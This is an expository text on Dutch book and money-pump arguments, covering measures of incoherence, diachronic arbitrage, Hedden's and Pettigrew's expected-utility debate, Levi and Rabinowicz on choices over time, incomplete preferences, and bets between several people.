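The choice of limit can also change which trades are best. Suppose she will buy tickets on the only three horses in a race at 60, 70 and 20 cents. If the second player has a limited number of tickets, he should sell her all three kinds, which guarantees him 50 cents, or 16.7 cents a ticket. Selling only the two expensive ones guarantees 15 cents a ticket. But if his escrow is limited, he should leave out the cheap ticket, on which he could lose 80 cents. Selling the other two guarantees him 30 cents on an escrow of 70 cents, a return of 43 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for all three. The example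 comes from *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999).

Measuring a sure gain or loss as a share of escrow gives strange results in extreme cases. If she will pay $1 for a ticket on an event and $1 for a ticket on its opposite, the second player can sell her both without risking anything, so his return on escrow has no upper limit. If she overpays for something of fixed value, such as a 50-cent coin, the most she can lose is what she is sure to lose, so her loss is 100 per cent of her escrow whether she pays 51 cents or 90.

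A cap on the total number of tickets has a different drawback, since it does not count repeated mistakes. If the woman also posts 60 and 70 cents for an unrelated bus, the second player still makes only 15 cents per ticket, because he gains nothing by splitting his one ticket between two equally good exploits. With a limit of one ticket of each kind, his gain doubles to 60 cents. Julia Staffel's *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares both sorts of measure and argues that one betting measure and a matching distance best suit a person's overall incoherence. Staffel had proposed that the second player take exactly one ticket or none on each event. De Bona and Finger found incoherent prices that this test does not detect because exploiting them requires unequal stakes, so they let the player take any fraction of a ticket, up to one.

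De Bona and Finger prove that no measure of incoherence can be zero exactly when the prices are coherent, change smoothly with the prices, and always ignore a price that seems to play no part in the incoherence. Suppose the prices are 51 cents for "snow and late", 50 cents for "snow and on time" and 80 cents for "snow". The first two are incoherent because they add up to more than $1, and the "snow" price seems to play no part because it is consistent with either of them alone. If "snow and late" drops to 50 cents, the first two prices become coherent, but the three together are still incoherent because "snow" would have to cost $1. A measure that ignored the "snow" price would shrink towards zero as the first price fell, then jump when it reached 50 cents. De Bona and Finger weaken the requirement to ignore such prices. With the cap of one ticket in total, the three original prices allow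 a sure gain of 7 cents, and the first two alone allow half a cent.

### Prices that change over time

Lewis's argument applies to a first player whose prices are coherent each day but who updates them by a faulty rule. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the first player's wealth a second player can take.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance of snow tonight. In the morning, she will price a "late" ticket at 70 cents if it has snowed and 30 cents if it hasn't, so her expected morning price is 50 cents. But tonight she charges 60 cents for the ticket.

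She has in effect made two forecasts for the same train, tonight's and the average of her possible morning forecasts. The total variation distance between two forecasts, *D*, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If there are finitely many outcomes, *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome. The forecasts here are 60–40 and 50–50, so *D* is 0.1.

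She starts with $110. In a version of Lewis's argument, the second player makes three trades with her, all at prices she considers fair. Tonight he sells her 100 "late" tickets and buys a contract from her that pays the morning price of 100 such tickets. In the morning he buys 100 "late" tickets from her.

| Her cash | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $110 | $110 |
| Buys 100 tickets tonight | −$60 | −$60 |
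| Sells the contract tonight | +$50 | +$50 |
| Pays out on the contract | −$70 | −$30 |
| Sells 100 tickets in the morning | +$70 | +$30 |
| At the end | $100 | $100 |

The tickets she bought and the tickets she sold pay the same amount, so she has lost $10, or one-eleventh of her wealth, whatever happens with the train.

He can't repeat the trades with 200 tickets because Reason and colleagues impose a credit limit. Her cash must always cover the most she could owe on everything she has sold, without counting on anything she holds. After the morning sale she could owe $100, and she has exactly $100. In general, if she starts with $1 and he trades α tickets, she loses α*D* and may owe α. The limit requires 1 − α*D* ≥ α, so α can be at most 1/(1 + *D*), and her loss is

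*D*/(1 + *D*).

No other set of trades on the train and the snow at her prices guarantees a larger loss. Suppose she starts with $1 and is sure to lose at least *L*. Let *f* be her net payout from the train tickets she traded tonight. She paid for *f* at tonight's prices, and all her other trades are fair by her average morning forecast. So *L* can't exceed the difference between the expected values of *f* under the two forecasts, which is at most *D* times the range of *f* (its highest value minus its lowest).

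The credit limit restricts that range. If she could owe at most *s* on the tickets she sold tonight, *f* is never below −*s*. After the morning trades, her cash has to cover *s* plus whatever she could owe on the morning's sales, so she finishes with at least *s* + *f*. But she finishes with at most 1 − *L*, so *f* is never above 1 − *L* − *s*. The range is therefore at most 1 − *L*, so *L* ≤ *D*(1 − *L*), which rearranges to *L* ≤ *D*/(1 + *D*).

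When *D* is 0.5, the second player can take a third of her wealth. Even when *D* is 1, he can take only half. A *D* of 1 would require her to be certain tonight of something she is certain to reject in the morning.

Schervish and colleagues had published a formula of the same form in 2002, for statisticians who always test a hypothesis at the 5 per cent significance level, however precise their measurements are. In their example, such a statistician behaves as if the hypothesis had a starting probability of 0.7586 at one level of precision and 0.6676 at a lower one. The difference is 0.091, so the largest sure loss is 0.091/1.091, or about 8.3 per cent of the statistician's escrow.

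A *D* of zero shows coherence only for the question asked. Suppose that tonight the woman puts the chance of a late train at 60 per cent given snow and 20 per cent given no snow, but that her morning prices will be 50 and 30 cents. Tonight's price and the average morning price are both 40 cents, so *D* is zero and the three trades earn nothing. If she also sells tickets that refund the price when it doesn't snow, Lewis's original bets still guarantee her a loss. Asking about "snow and late" instead of "late" reveals the incoherence, because her forecast for that event is 0.30 tonight but averages 0.25 in the morning. Reason and colleagues therefore define coherence separately for each target and each kind of new information.

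### Mistakes in setting up the search

A linear program gives the right answer for the outcomes entered into it, but a missing outcome can turn an apparent sure gain into a loss. Saguillo mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners although the platform could pay out on only one. Suppose a first player buys tickets on two finalists from a second player for 60 and 50 cents. If one finalist wins, the second player pays out $1 of the $1.10 he collected and keeps 10 cents. If the finalists share the title and the first player's rules pay on both tickets, he owes $2 and loses 90 cents.

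Including an impossible outcome is safer than leaving out a possible one, because it can only lower the guaranteed gain. It may, however, hide a real exploit. Kato (2026) makes a similar point about tests of prediction software in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. Entering a wrong logical relation between two questions makes the test refute the wrong thing, but entering one that is too weak only makes the result less severe.

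Such errors are common when the questions are in ordinary language. Saguillo used a language model to look for logical links among 305 Polymarket markets on the 2024 American elections, which form 46,360 pairs. The model classed 1,576 pairs as linked. A program that checked for the right kind of link kept 374 of these, and a manual check kept 13. For example, the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college and the Senate with the House.

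Asking for too few prices causes the opposite error. Adding an event to the list can never reduce the second player's best gain, since he can decline to trade the new ticket. Removing an event may eliminate the gain, as in the stock example, where any two of the three prices are coherent.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example in which the exploit needs six prices. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60 per cent of patients. These claims conflict, because the studies imply that patients have 1.8 of the genes on average, and the doctor's hypothesis requires at least 2. Suppose the doctor buys and sells tickets that pay $1 depending on the genes of a patient picked at random. A ticket on each gene costs 60 cents. A ticket that pays if the patient has at least one of a given pair of genes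 costs $1, since the hypothesis makes it certain to pay. The second player buys the three gene tickets for $1.80 and sells the doctor the three pair tickets for $3.

| Genes the patient has | He collects | He pays out | His gain, with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1.20 |
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $2 | $3 | $0.20 |
| 3 | $3 | $3 | $1.20 |

He gains at least 20 cents, even if the hypothesis is false. Removing any one of the six prices leaves the other five coherent.

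Rounding can create a small exploit or hide one. If three horses are equally likely to win and the first player prices each ticket at 33 cents, the second player can buy all three for 99 cents and collect $1. Prices of 40.4 cents for each of two exclusive events and 80 cents for "either" are incoherent, but rounding them to whole cents makes them coherent. Rounding coherent prices to four decimal places moves each price by at most 0.00005, so by the distance formula it can't produce a sure gain of more than 0.00005 per unit staked. The 0.011 in the stock example is over 200 times larger.

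The program also assumes that the second player can make all his trades at the posted prices. Saguillo points out that on Polymarket one order may go through while another fails, which leaves the trader with an ordinary bet. He left small mispricings out of his count partly for this reason.

### Too many outcomes

Ten separate yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 combined outcomes, and each extra question doubles that total. Saguillo estimates that a naive comparison of two markets with *n* and *m* possible answers takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ steps. To make the search manageable, he reduced large markets to their four most heavily traded answers plus "anything else".

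Finger explains that checking whether a list of probabilities is coherent is the same task as "probabilistic satisfiability", which is NP-complete. In such problems, a correct "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. The evidence for coherence is short because, if *k* prices are coherent, some assignment of probabilities to at most *k* + 1 of the outcomes produces them. An exploit is also short to write down, but confirming that it never loses may require searching all the outcomes.

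Programs use column generation to avoid listing every outcome. A program starts with a few outcomes and finds stakes that win in all of them. A logic solver then looks for a possible outcome in which those stakes fail. If it finds one, the program adds it to the list and tries again. If there is none, the stakes win in every possible outcome and the exploit is genuine. If no stakes win in every listed outcome, the prices are coherent. The number of rounds can still grow exponentially, but many large problems are manageable in practice.

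Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) used a related approach in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* for bets on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) possible outcomes. Keeping prices free of arbitrage in such a market is extremely hard in the worst case, but an integer-programming solver, which searches for the best whole-number solution, handled real bets.

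A faster search looks only at small groups of statements. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that with a fixed limit on group size, computing time grows only as a power of the number of statements, and that raising the limit never lowers the largest gain found. A search limited to pairs would miss the stock exploit, and one limited to groups of five would miss the doctor's.

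## Inconsistent preferences that nobody can exploit

A search for an exploit starts from posted prices, but most people don't post any, so someone has to work out from their beliefs and preferences which trades they would accept. Two people with the same inconsistent beliefs may accept different trades, leaving one certain to lose money and the other safe.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in some statement *p* and also 0.6 in not-*p*. A man offers her a ticket for $5.50 that pays $10 if *p* is true. She could price the ticket by multiplying the prize by her credence, which gives $6, and buy it. Or she could weigh what she might gain against what she might lose. She gains $4.50 if *p* is true and loses $5.50 if it isn't, so the purchase is worth

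0.6 × 4.50 − 0.6 × 5.50 = −0.60,

and she turns it down.

Pricing and weighing always agree when a person's credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1, but hers don't. If she prices tickets, the man can sell her one on *p* and one on not-*p* for $5.50 each, collect $11 and pay out $10. If she weighs gains against losses, she trades exactly like someone with a credence of 0.5 in each. She will pay at most $5 for either ticket, so he can't profit from selling her both. Her beliefs are equally inconsistent in both cases, but only the pricing strategy is incoherent.

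### Hedden's argument

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, uses this difference against the Dutch book argument. He thinks people should weigh gains against losses when they bet because they should make every other decision that way. By this method, the most a person should pay for a $1 ticket on *p* is her credence in *p* divided by the sum of her credences in *p* and not-*p*. Hedden answers the objection that such averages make sense only for credences that obey the laws of probability by pointing out that the formula still produces a number. He offers to call the result "schmexpected utility" if the usual name causes trouble.

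He then describes credences that break the laws of probability but lead to no Dutch book at all. There are three possible outcomes.

| Statement | Credence | Credence in its opposite | Most she pays for a $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1, 2 or 3 happens | 0.9 | 0 | $1 |
| Outcome 1 happens | 0.7 | 0 | $1 |
| Outcome 1 or 2 happens | 0.8 | 0 | $1 |
| Outcome 1 or 3 happens | 0.8 | 0 | $1 |

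One of the three outcomes must happen, yet her credence that one of them will is only 0.9. She also gives outcome 2 a credence of zero, yet her credence is 0.7 in outcome 1 and 0.8 in "outcome 1 or 2". But she bets like someone who is certain of outcome 1. If a bet would lose her money in outcome 1, she gives that loss some weight and gives no weight to any gain in the other outcomes, so she refuses. A Dutch book must lose her money in every outcome, so at least one of its bets loses in outcome 1, and she will refuse that bet.

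Some philosophers reply that a credence is a betting price, as de Finetti thought. Hedden sees no reason to judge bets by a different rule from everything else a person does.

Much of the Dutch book argument survives his objection. If a person's credences in each statement and its opposite add up to 1, pricing and weighing agree, and any other breach of the laws of probability exposes her to a sure loss. But the Dutch book argument can't show that those credences have to add up to 1. Hedden adds that someone might reject this requirement on principle. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that every statement is either true or false, so they might have credences in *p* and not-*p* that add up to less than 1. He concludes that if such credences are irrational, that is a basic fact about rationality that no betting argument explains.

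### Pettigrew's replies

In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew, 2018), both methods give odd results. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in both a statement and its negation. By the pricing method, she should pay £98 for a ticket worth £100 if the statement is true, although she is as confident of losing £98 as of gaining £2. The weighing method seems more sensible here.

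But the weighing method goes wrong in the case of Dima and Esther, who both have a credence of zero that tomorrow will be dry. Esther's credence in rain is 0.99 and Dima's is 0.01. Neither gives any weight to losing a bet on rain, so the method implies that both should pay £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Surely Dima may refuse, since she thinks rain has only a 1 per cent chance.

Weighing can also give one person two conflicting answers. Pettigrew imagines Cináed, who must choose between paying £4 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and paying £4 for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. His credence in rain is 0.6 and in no rain 0.4, so the rain ticket looks better by £2. But he also has credences of 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. If he uses those four credences instead, the no-rain ticket looks better by £2. Pettigrew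 suggests that weighing therefore can't be compulsory. Hedden responds to such cases by blaming the credences.

In one reply to Hedden, Pettigrew permits both methods. The woman with two credences of 0.6 may then buy both $10 tickets for $5.50 each, and Pettigrew thinks credences that permit a sure loss are irrational. This is stricter than the usual standard, by which credences are irrational only if they require the loss. It also faults her credences and not her strategy, because she has no strategy until she settles on a method.

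His other reply accepts weighing and does without bets. He gives Hedden's imaginary player a choice between two packages.

| Package | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Her valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £78 | £77 | £77 | £54.60 |
| B | £74 | £74 | £75 | £59.20 |

Package A pays more than package B in every outcome. She values A at 0.7 × 78 = 54.6, because she gives no weight to "outcome 2 or 3". She values B at 0.8 × 74 = 59.2, because it pays the same in outcomes 1 and 2 and she gives no weight to outcome 3. So she chooses B. Decision theorists call B dominated, because another available option is better whatever happens.

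If she owns A, a second player can offer her B in exchange and gain at least £2 in every outcome, but she will accept only if she compares the two packages as wholes. If she instead considers what the swap would change, she sees a loss of £4, £3 or £2, values it at 0.7 × −4 = −£2.80, and keeps A. Her rule for weighing gains against losses does not determine which of these comparisons she makes.

Pettigrew proves that weighing never leads a player to a dominated package if and only if her credences are ordinary probabilities multiplied by one fixed number no greater than 1. A player who halved all her probabilities would make the same choices as before, so she would still avoid dominated packages. To show how she could lose money, Pettigrew returns to the example of Dima. He thinks that even people who favour weighing should admit that Dima may price her ticket by her credence, since she gives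 its opposite no credence at all. If they do, someone with a credence of 0.5 in a certainty should accept £50 for a ticket that is bound to pay £100.

### Remembering and looking ahead

The same preferences are also compatible with different strategies. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. She lost three cents to a waiter because she judged each swap separately.

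The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that if she remembers her earlier trades, she can refuse the last swap, because she knows it would bring back the cup she started with and leave her three cents poorer. She can do this without giving up any of her preferences between cups. Schick made the same point about bets, whose value may depend on what other bets a person has made. In an extreme case from Schwarz, someone who has staked a lot on making no more bets today may be unwilling to buy another ticket on anything, whatever her credences are.

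A player can also plan ahead. The usual method is backward induction, working out the last choice first and then reasoning back to the present. Suppose the waiter goes home as soon as the coffee drinker refuses a swap. She starts with one lump, and he will offer her three lumps, then two, then one, charging a cent each time. She knows she would accept the last swap if she reached it, so accepting the second would leave her with her original coffee and three cents less. She would rather keep the three-lump cup, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second. She has paid one cent for a coffee she prefers, and the waiter has no sure profit.

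### A waiter who keeps coming back

Rabinowicz shows in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that looking ahead doesn't always help. Suppose the waiter comes to the table exactly three times and repeats any offer she refused on his previous visit. The number of swaps she makes determines what she ends up with.

| Swaps made | She has |
|---|---|
| 0 | One lump |
| 1 | Three lumps, minus 1 cent |
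| 2 | Two lumps, minus 2 cents |
| 3 | One lump, minus 3 cents |

She prefers each row to the one above it, so she will accept on the waiter's last visit, whatever she has by then. On his second visit, she knows that accepting will leave her with one more swap in total than refusing would, and she prefers that result. The same is true on his first visit. She accepts all three times and ends up with her original coffee and three cents less, although she knew this would happen from the start. If she refuses once, the waiter brings the offer back.

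The case was similar with the persistent bookie, who made his morning offer whether or not the woman had traded in the evening. She didn't even need backward induction there, because the evening trades improved her position whatever she did in the morning.

Critics have a good objection to backward induction. To decide what to do on the first visit, the coffee drinker has to predict what she would do on the second if she refused the first offer. But by her own reasoning, refusing would be a mistake, so it is not clear why she should trust herself to reason well afterwards.

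Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump in which backward induction always leads the player to stop at once. She never has to predict her behaviour after a mistake. With the coffees, it could go like this:

1. The waiter offers her a one-lump coffee for a cent.
2. If she declines, he offers her a two-lump coffee for nothing.
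3. If she declines that too, he lets her choose between one lump and three, also for nothing.

At the last stage she would choose three lumps. She prefers two lumps to three, so she would accept the free two-lump coffee at the stage before. But she prefers one lump to two, even if it costs her a cent, so she pays the waiter for the one-lump coffee straight away. She could have had the same coffee for free by declining twice and choosing it at the last stage. As with the player who paid to lock a switch, her loss is measured against a plan that she knows she wouldn't carry out.

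### Deciding everything at once

She could escape the persistent waiter by making a plan and keeping to it, even if she would ordinarily prefer to change it halfway through. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. As Rabinowicz understands him, McClennen saw the plan as a fair compromise between a person's earlier and later selves, who all do better if they stick to it.

Rabinowicz argues more broadly that a player who is competent at logic and arithmetic and prefers more money to less can be exploited only if she decides on offers separately, as the woman in Lewis's diachronic Dutch book did. This applies to money pumps and to Dutch books offered all at once. A single bet is enough to exploit someone who misprices a certainty, but she must either have failed to see that it is a certainty or not mind losing money, so she doesn't meet his conditions.

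On this view, betting arguments show that a person should have consistent preferences if she wants to be able to decide things one at a time without losing money, as most people do. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) makes the related argument that the central requirements of decision theory can be justified as a means to an end only to people who want their choices to be stable over time and across different situations.

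Deciding on bets separately can also make a player miss a sure gain. Suppose she thinks only that the chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, and she judges each bet by the least favourable number in that range. Someone offers her a $10 ticket that pays $25 on heads and another $10 ticket that pays $25 on tails. Together they would guarantee her a $5 profit. Judged separately, each has a worst-case expected value of −$5, so she refuses both. She misses a sure gain, but she isn't exploited, because nobody profits from her refusal. Rabinowicz notes that spreading the offers over time helps her here. If she looks ahead, she can see that she will want the tails ticket once she has the heads ticket, so she buys both.

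Making one decision about everything doesn't tell the coffee drinker which coffee to choose. Whichever she picks, there is another she prefers. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought this was the real problem with cyclic preferences, and that we can see it without a money pump. Rabinowicz disagrees. He thinks a person might find one cup acceptable when choosing among all three, even though she would choose a different cup over it if those were the only two. He calls such a cycle "benign".

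### Levi's view of arguments across time

Levi also rejected money pump and diachronic Dutch book arguments altogether. Skyrms wrote in 1993 that he, Levi and Patrick Maher now substantially agreed about the persistent bookie. But Levi argued in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that such arguments don't prove what they are meant to.

Rabinowicz explains that someone who accepts a Dutch book all at once chooses a dominated option, because refusing every bet would have been better whatever happened. When the persistent waiter first comes to the table, however, the coffee drinker can only accept or refuse that one swap. She can predict what she will do on his later visits, but she can't decide it yet. Since she can't refuse all the swaps at any single moment, she never chooses a dominated option. Levi compared the three cents she pays to a tax on her preferences. A person might change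 her preferences to avoid a tax, but Levi thought that rationality doesn't demand this, and that it would be like the fox who decided the grapes were sour.

Hedden reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He holds that a person's options at any time are only the decisions she can make then, so a series of choices made over an afternoon cannot be rational or irrational as a whole.

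Rabinowicz answers Levi by changing the story slightly, so that the coffee drinker could settle all three decisions at the start but never does. Like the person who is offered several bets at once, she has the option of refusing everything and overlooks it, so if the Dutch book shows a fault, the money pump does too.

Levi replied that it is always irrational to ignore an available option, whether the offers come together or hours apart. This would undermine both kinds of argument, because the fault would lie in how the player decides, not in her beliefs or preferences. Rabinowicz considers this much too demanding, since every decision leaves out some more detailed alternative. He suggests a weaker rule, that a person considering a dominated option should also consider at least one option that dominates it. The coffee drinker obeys this rule because she never considers "accept all three swaps"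 as an option.

Rabinowicz thinks arguments about choices over time give people a better reason to keep their preferences consistent than arguments about bets offered all at once. Levi ranks the two the other way round. Rabinowicz's reason is that to fall for a Dutch book offered all at once, a player has to look at each bet as if the others weren't being offered, which he compares to wearing blinkers, whereas it is normal to leave tomorrow's decisions until tomorrow.

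The definition of incoherence used here applies to a player's whole strategy, and the coffee drinker could have followed the strategy of refusing every offer. Her strategy against the persistent waiter is therefore incoherent, even if Levi is right that she made no mistake on any single visit.

### Preferences with gaps

Some people can't rank two things. Suppose a woman owns a painting, and a man has a bundle of letters that her grandmother wrote. She prefers neither to the other, even if a dollar is added to the painting. If she thought they were equally good, the extra dollar would make her prefer the painting. Economists call her preferences incomplete. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, doesn't allow incomplete preferences.

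The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that might exploit them. The man offers the letters for the painting, and the woman has no preference against the trade, so she may accept. He then offers the painting back for the letters and a dollar. She doesn't prefer keeping the letters to having the painting and a dollar less, so she may accept again. She would then have her painting back but be a dollar poorer.

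Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, argues that she can easily avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything she considers worse than something she has already turned down. After giving up the painting, she won't take it back if that leaves her a dollar poorer, because that is worse than if she had kept it.

Thornley also argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead, and has no cycles in her preferences. She gives up the painting only if she foresees a later result that isn't worse than it. To make her act against her preferences, the policy would then have to rule out a result that is worse than the painting but that she prefers to everything still allowed. Everything still allowed would then also be worse than the painting, so she wouldn't have given it up.

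Thornley disputes a common argument in AI safety: any sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it would choose dominated options. The argument fails if a system can have incomplete preferences and still avoid such options.

One objection is that past trades shouldn't matter. Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the assumption that the rational choice depends only on what can still happen. The woman with the policy refuses to trade the letters for the painting with a dollar less if she used to own the painting, but she might accept the same trade if she had owned the letters all along. Thornley thinks this is reasonable and doubts the assumption, though the policy does require her to remember what she turned down.

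Other critics argue that a player who keeps making commitments like this will gradually fill in the gaps in her preferences. Once she has given up the painting, she behaves as if she preferred the letters to the painting with a dollar less. They add that a simpler policy, refusing any trade that isn't clearly an improvement, can leave a player worse off than she needs to be. Suppose she starts with a scratched painting and could swap it for the letters, then swap the letters for an undamaged copy. Under the simpler policy, she refuses the letters and keeps the scratched painting. Thornley agrees that this policy leads to dominated choices, but replies that players with incomplete preferences don't have to follow it.

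Someone who agrees with Pettigrew that credences are at fault if they permit a sure loss might say the same about preferences with gaps. But whether the man gets his dollar depends on the woman's strategy. He is sure to get it if she accepts every trade that she has no preference against, he may get it if she sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses, and he gets nothing if she follows Thornley's policy.

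### Reacting too little to evidence

A player's beliefs can also be inconsistent over time because she changes them too much or too little when she learns something. Whether an opponent can exploit this depends on what he can see. *The Perils of Overreaction* (Von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies an opponent who knows her updating rule but doesn't see her evidence, and who makes his offers after she has seen it. In this paper, she counts as exploited if he can cause her an expected loss, even if it isn't a sure one.

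Suppose both players start with a credence of 0.5 that a train will be late. The woman then reads a forecast that the man hasn't seen. The forecast was equally likely to predict snow or no snow.

| Forecast | Correct credence in "late" | If she overreacts | If she underreacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| No snow | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If she overreacts, he can offer her a $1 "late" ticket for 80 cents. She buys it only when the forecast is for snow, and it is then worth 75 cents, so she loses 5 cents on average each time she buys. He can make the loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes.

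If she underreacts, she thinks the ticket is worth only 60 cents after a forecast of snow. He might try to buy one from her for 65 cents, since it is actually worth 75. But she will be even happier to sell at that price after a forecast of no snow, when the ticket is worth only 25 cents. He can't tell which forecast she has read, so on average he pays 65 cents for a ticket worth 50.

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that no set of offers can give an expected loss to a player who underreacts to every signal she might receive, counting correct updating as the limiting case of underreaction. When there are only two possible signals, as here, every other player can be exploited, including one who updates in the wrong direction. If the woman's credence fell to 0.40 after a forecast of snow and correctly to 0.25 after a forecast of no snow, the man could offer 45 cents for a ticket. She would sell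 in both cases, and the ticket would be worth 50 cents on average.

They suggest this may help explain why people in simple experiments more often underreact than overreact, since underreaction is the safer mistake.

Underreacting to evidence is safe only against an opponent who doesn't see that evidence. In Lewis's diachronic Dutch book, both players see whether it has snowed, and a player who underreacts would lose for certain. So a player who is safe only because her opponent knows less may still have an incoherent strategy in a game where both see the evidence.

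### A loss that nobody collects

These ways of escaping exploitation may make betting arguments seem to show little about rational belief. Christensen (1996) reports that many critics thought so from the start. They pointed out that no bookies know people's credences and can force them to bet, so it is hard to see why a loss that will never happen should affect what anyone believes.

Defenders answer that the point is the inconsistency, not the loss. On Christensen's reading, as Hedden describes it, someone with inconsistent credences judges the fairness of bets inconsistently, which is a fault in her thinking even if she hates gambling and never meets a bookie. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt, 1993) treats the bookie's story as a dramatization of an argument, and finds more value in that argument than most of its critics do.

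Skyrms once said that a person open to a Dutch book must be logically confused, because she judges the same arrangement fair when she sees it as three bets and bad when she sees it as one. Rabinowicz thinks this is unfair to her, because she may value the whole differently from the sum of its parts, as people often do. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives.

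Hedden says his objection also applies to Christensen's reading. The woman who has a credence of 0.6 in both *p* and not-*p*, but never pays more than $5 for a $10 ticket on either, judges those bets consistently. For choices over time, Hedden agrees that a sure loss is a symptom, but points out that symptoms can have many causes and sometimes appear in people who aren't ill, such as the driver who distrusts the opinion she will have after three drinks. He thinks each set of preferences has to be judged on its own merits.

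Defenders can accept much of this and still say that avoiding a loss does not remove the fault. Lewis himself thought that contradictory opinions were irrational whether or not they were risky. The coffee drinker who remembers her earlier trades and refuses the last swap has saved her money, but her preferences are still circular.

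## Consistent players who can be exploited together

The coffee drinker's preferences conflict even when nobody can profit from them. Conversely, people whose individual beliefs and preferences are consistent can lose money as a group. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a train is late. Ruth will buy or sell it at 70 cents, and Karl will buy or sell it at 40 cents. A third person buys a ticket from Karl for 40 cents and sells it to Ruth for 70.

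| Train | Ruth | Karl | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | +$0.30 | −$0.60 | −$0.30 |
| Not late | −$0.70 | +$0.40 | −$0.30 |

Ruth prices "not late" at 30 cents and Karl prices it at 60, and each one's prices for "late" and "not late" add up to $1. Neither is sure to lose, since Ruth comes out ahead if the train is late and Karl does if it isn't, but their combined money is certain to fall. The third person needs to know both prices, but doesn't need to know how likely the train is to be late.

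Karl and Ruth may even welcome the bookie's offers. If he pays Karl 45 cents and charges Ruth 65, each expects to gain 5 cents on average, and he still keeps 20 cents. Bradley (2024) points out in *How to lose your memory without losing your money* that two people with different credences will happily bet against each other and pay a bookie a small fee to arrange it.

Ruth and Karl could keep the money by trading with each other, without agreeing about the train. Suppose each has $100, and an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the money. At 55 cents a ticket, Ruth would want to buy about 61 tickets and Karl would want to sell that many. Ruth would then have $127 if the train is late and $67 if it isn't. She would still be 70 per cent confident that it will be late, but an extra dollar would matter more to her if it weren't, so she would pay only 55 cents for another ticket.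 Karl would have $73 if the train is late and $133 if it isn't. He would also price the next ticket at 55 cents, so the third person could no longer make anything from them.

*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) describes this as a general feature of markets. A trader's price reflects both her credence and how much she would value money in each outcome. Arbitrage pushes traders' prices together, but their credences may stay as far apart as before.

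### Spouses and past selves

In 1991 David Christensen used a married couple to attack diachronic Dutch books. In his example, which Easwaran and Stern quote in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, his credence in rain is 25 per cent and his wife's is 50. A bookie persuades him to risk $3 to win $1 if it stays dry, and her to risk $2 to win $2 if it rains. The couple lose $1 either way, because the bookie collects $3 and pays out $2 if it rains, and collects $2 and pays out $1 if it doesn't.

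If the husband's later self takes the wife's place, the result is a diachronic Dutch book. In one of Bradley's examples, a person who is 50 per cent confident that a day will be cloudy pays £5 for a ticket worth £10 if it isn't. Later she is 90 per cent confident and pays £9 for a ticket worth £11 if it is cloudy. She loses £3 if the day is cloudy and £4 if it isn't.

People don't usually consider a husband and wife irrational just because they disagree about the weather. Christensen asked why disagreeing with one's past self should be any worse. He argued that the sure loss does not show that the person is irrational unless there is an independent reason why a person's beliefs at different times should fit together.

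A couple can lose money even when they agree, if one of them thinks they disagree. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) describes a woman who is 75 per cent confident of some claim and 75 per cent confident that her husband will bet against it. She risks $21 to win $7 on the claim and $15 to win $5 on her guess about him. He then risks $15 to win $5 on whichever side of the claim he favours.

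| The claim is | Husband bets | Bookie's gain |
|---|---|---|
| True | For it | $3 |
| True | Against it | $3 |
| False | For it | $51 |
| False | Against it | $11 |

The bookie doesn't have to know what the husband thinks. Miller concludes that there is no principled way to condemn Dutch books against one person at one time while excusing those across times or between people. He traces all of them to errors that nobody involved can detect and correct, as when computer processors send conflicting reports and there is no trusted way to settle which is right. A person who never made such errors might be ideally rational, but Miller doesn't think this is a standard for human beings.

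### Answers to Christensen

Bradley answers that an equally informed bookie can't exploit ordinary changes of mind. To exploit the person whose credence in clouds rises from 50 to 90 per cent, a bookie must know at the start that it will rise. If the person also knew this, and knew it would rise because she would learn something, she would raise her credence at once and refuse the first bet.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone who has forgotten something. If she knows that a new bet would combine with an earlier one to guarantee a loss, she can work out which way her opinion has moved since she placed the first. If she thinks she knew more then, she should move back towards her old opinion and refuse the new bet.

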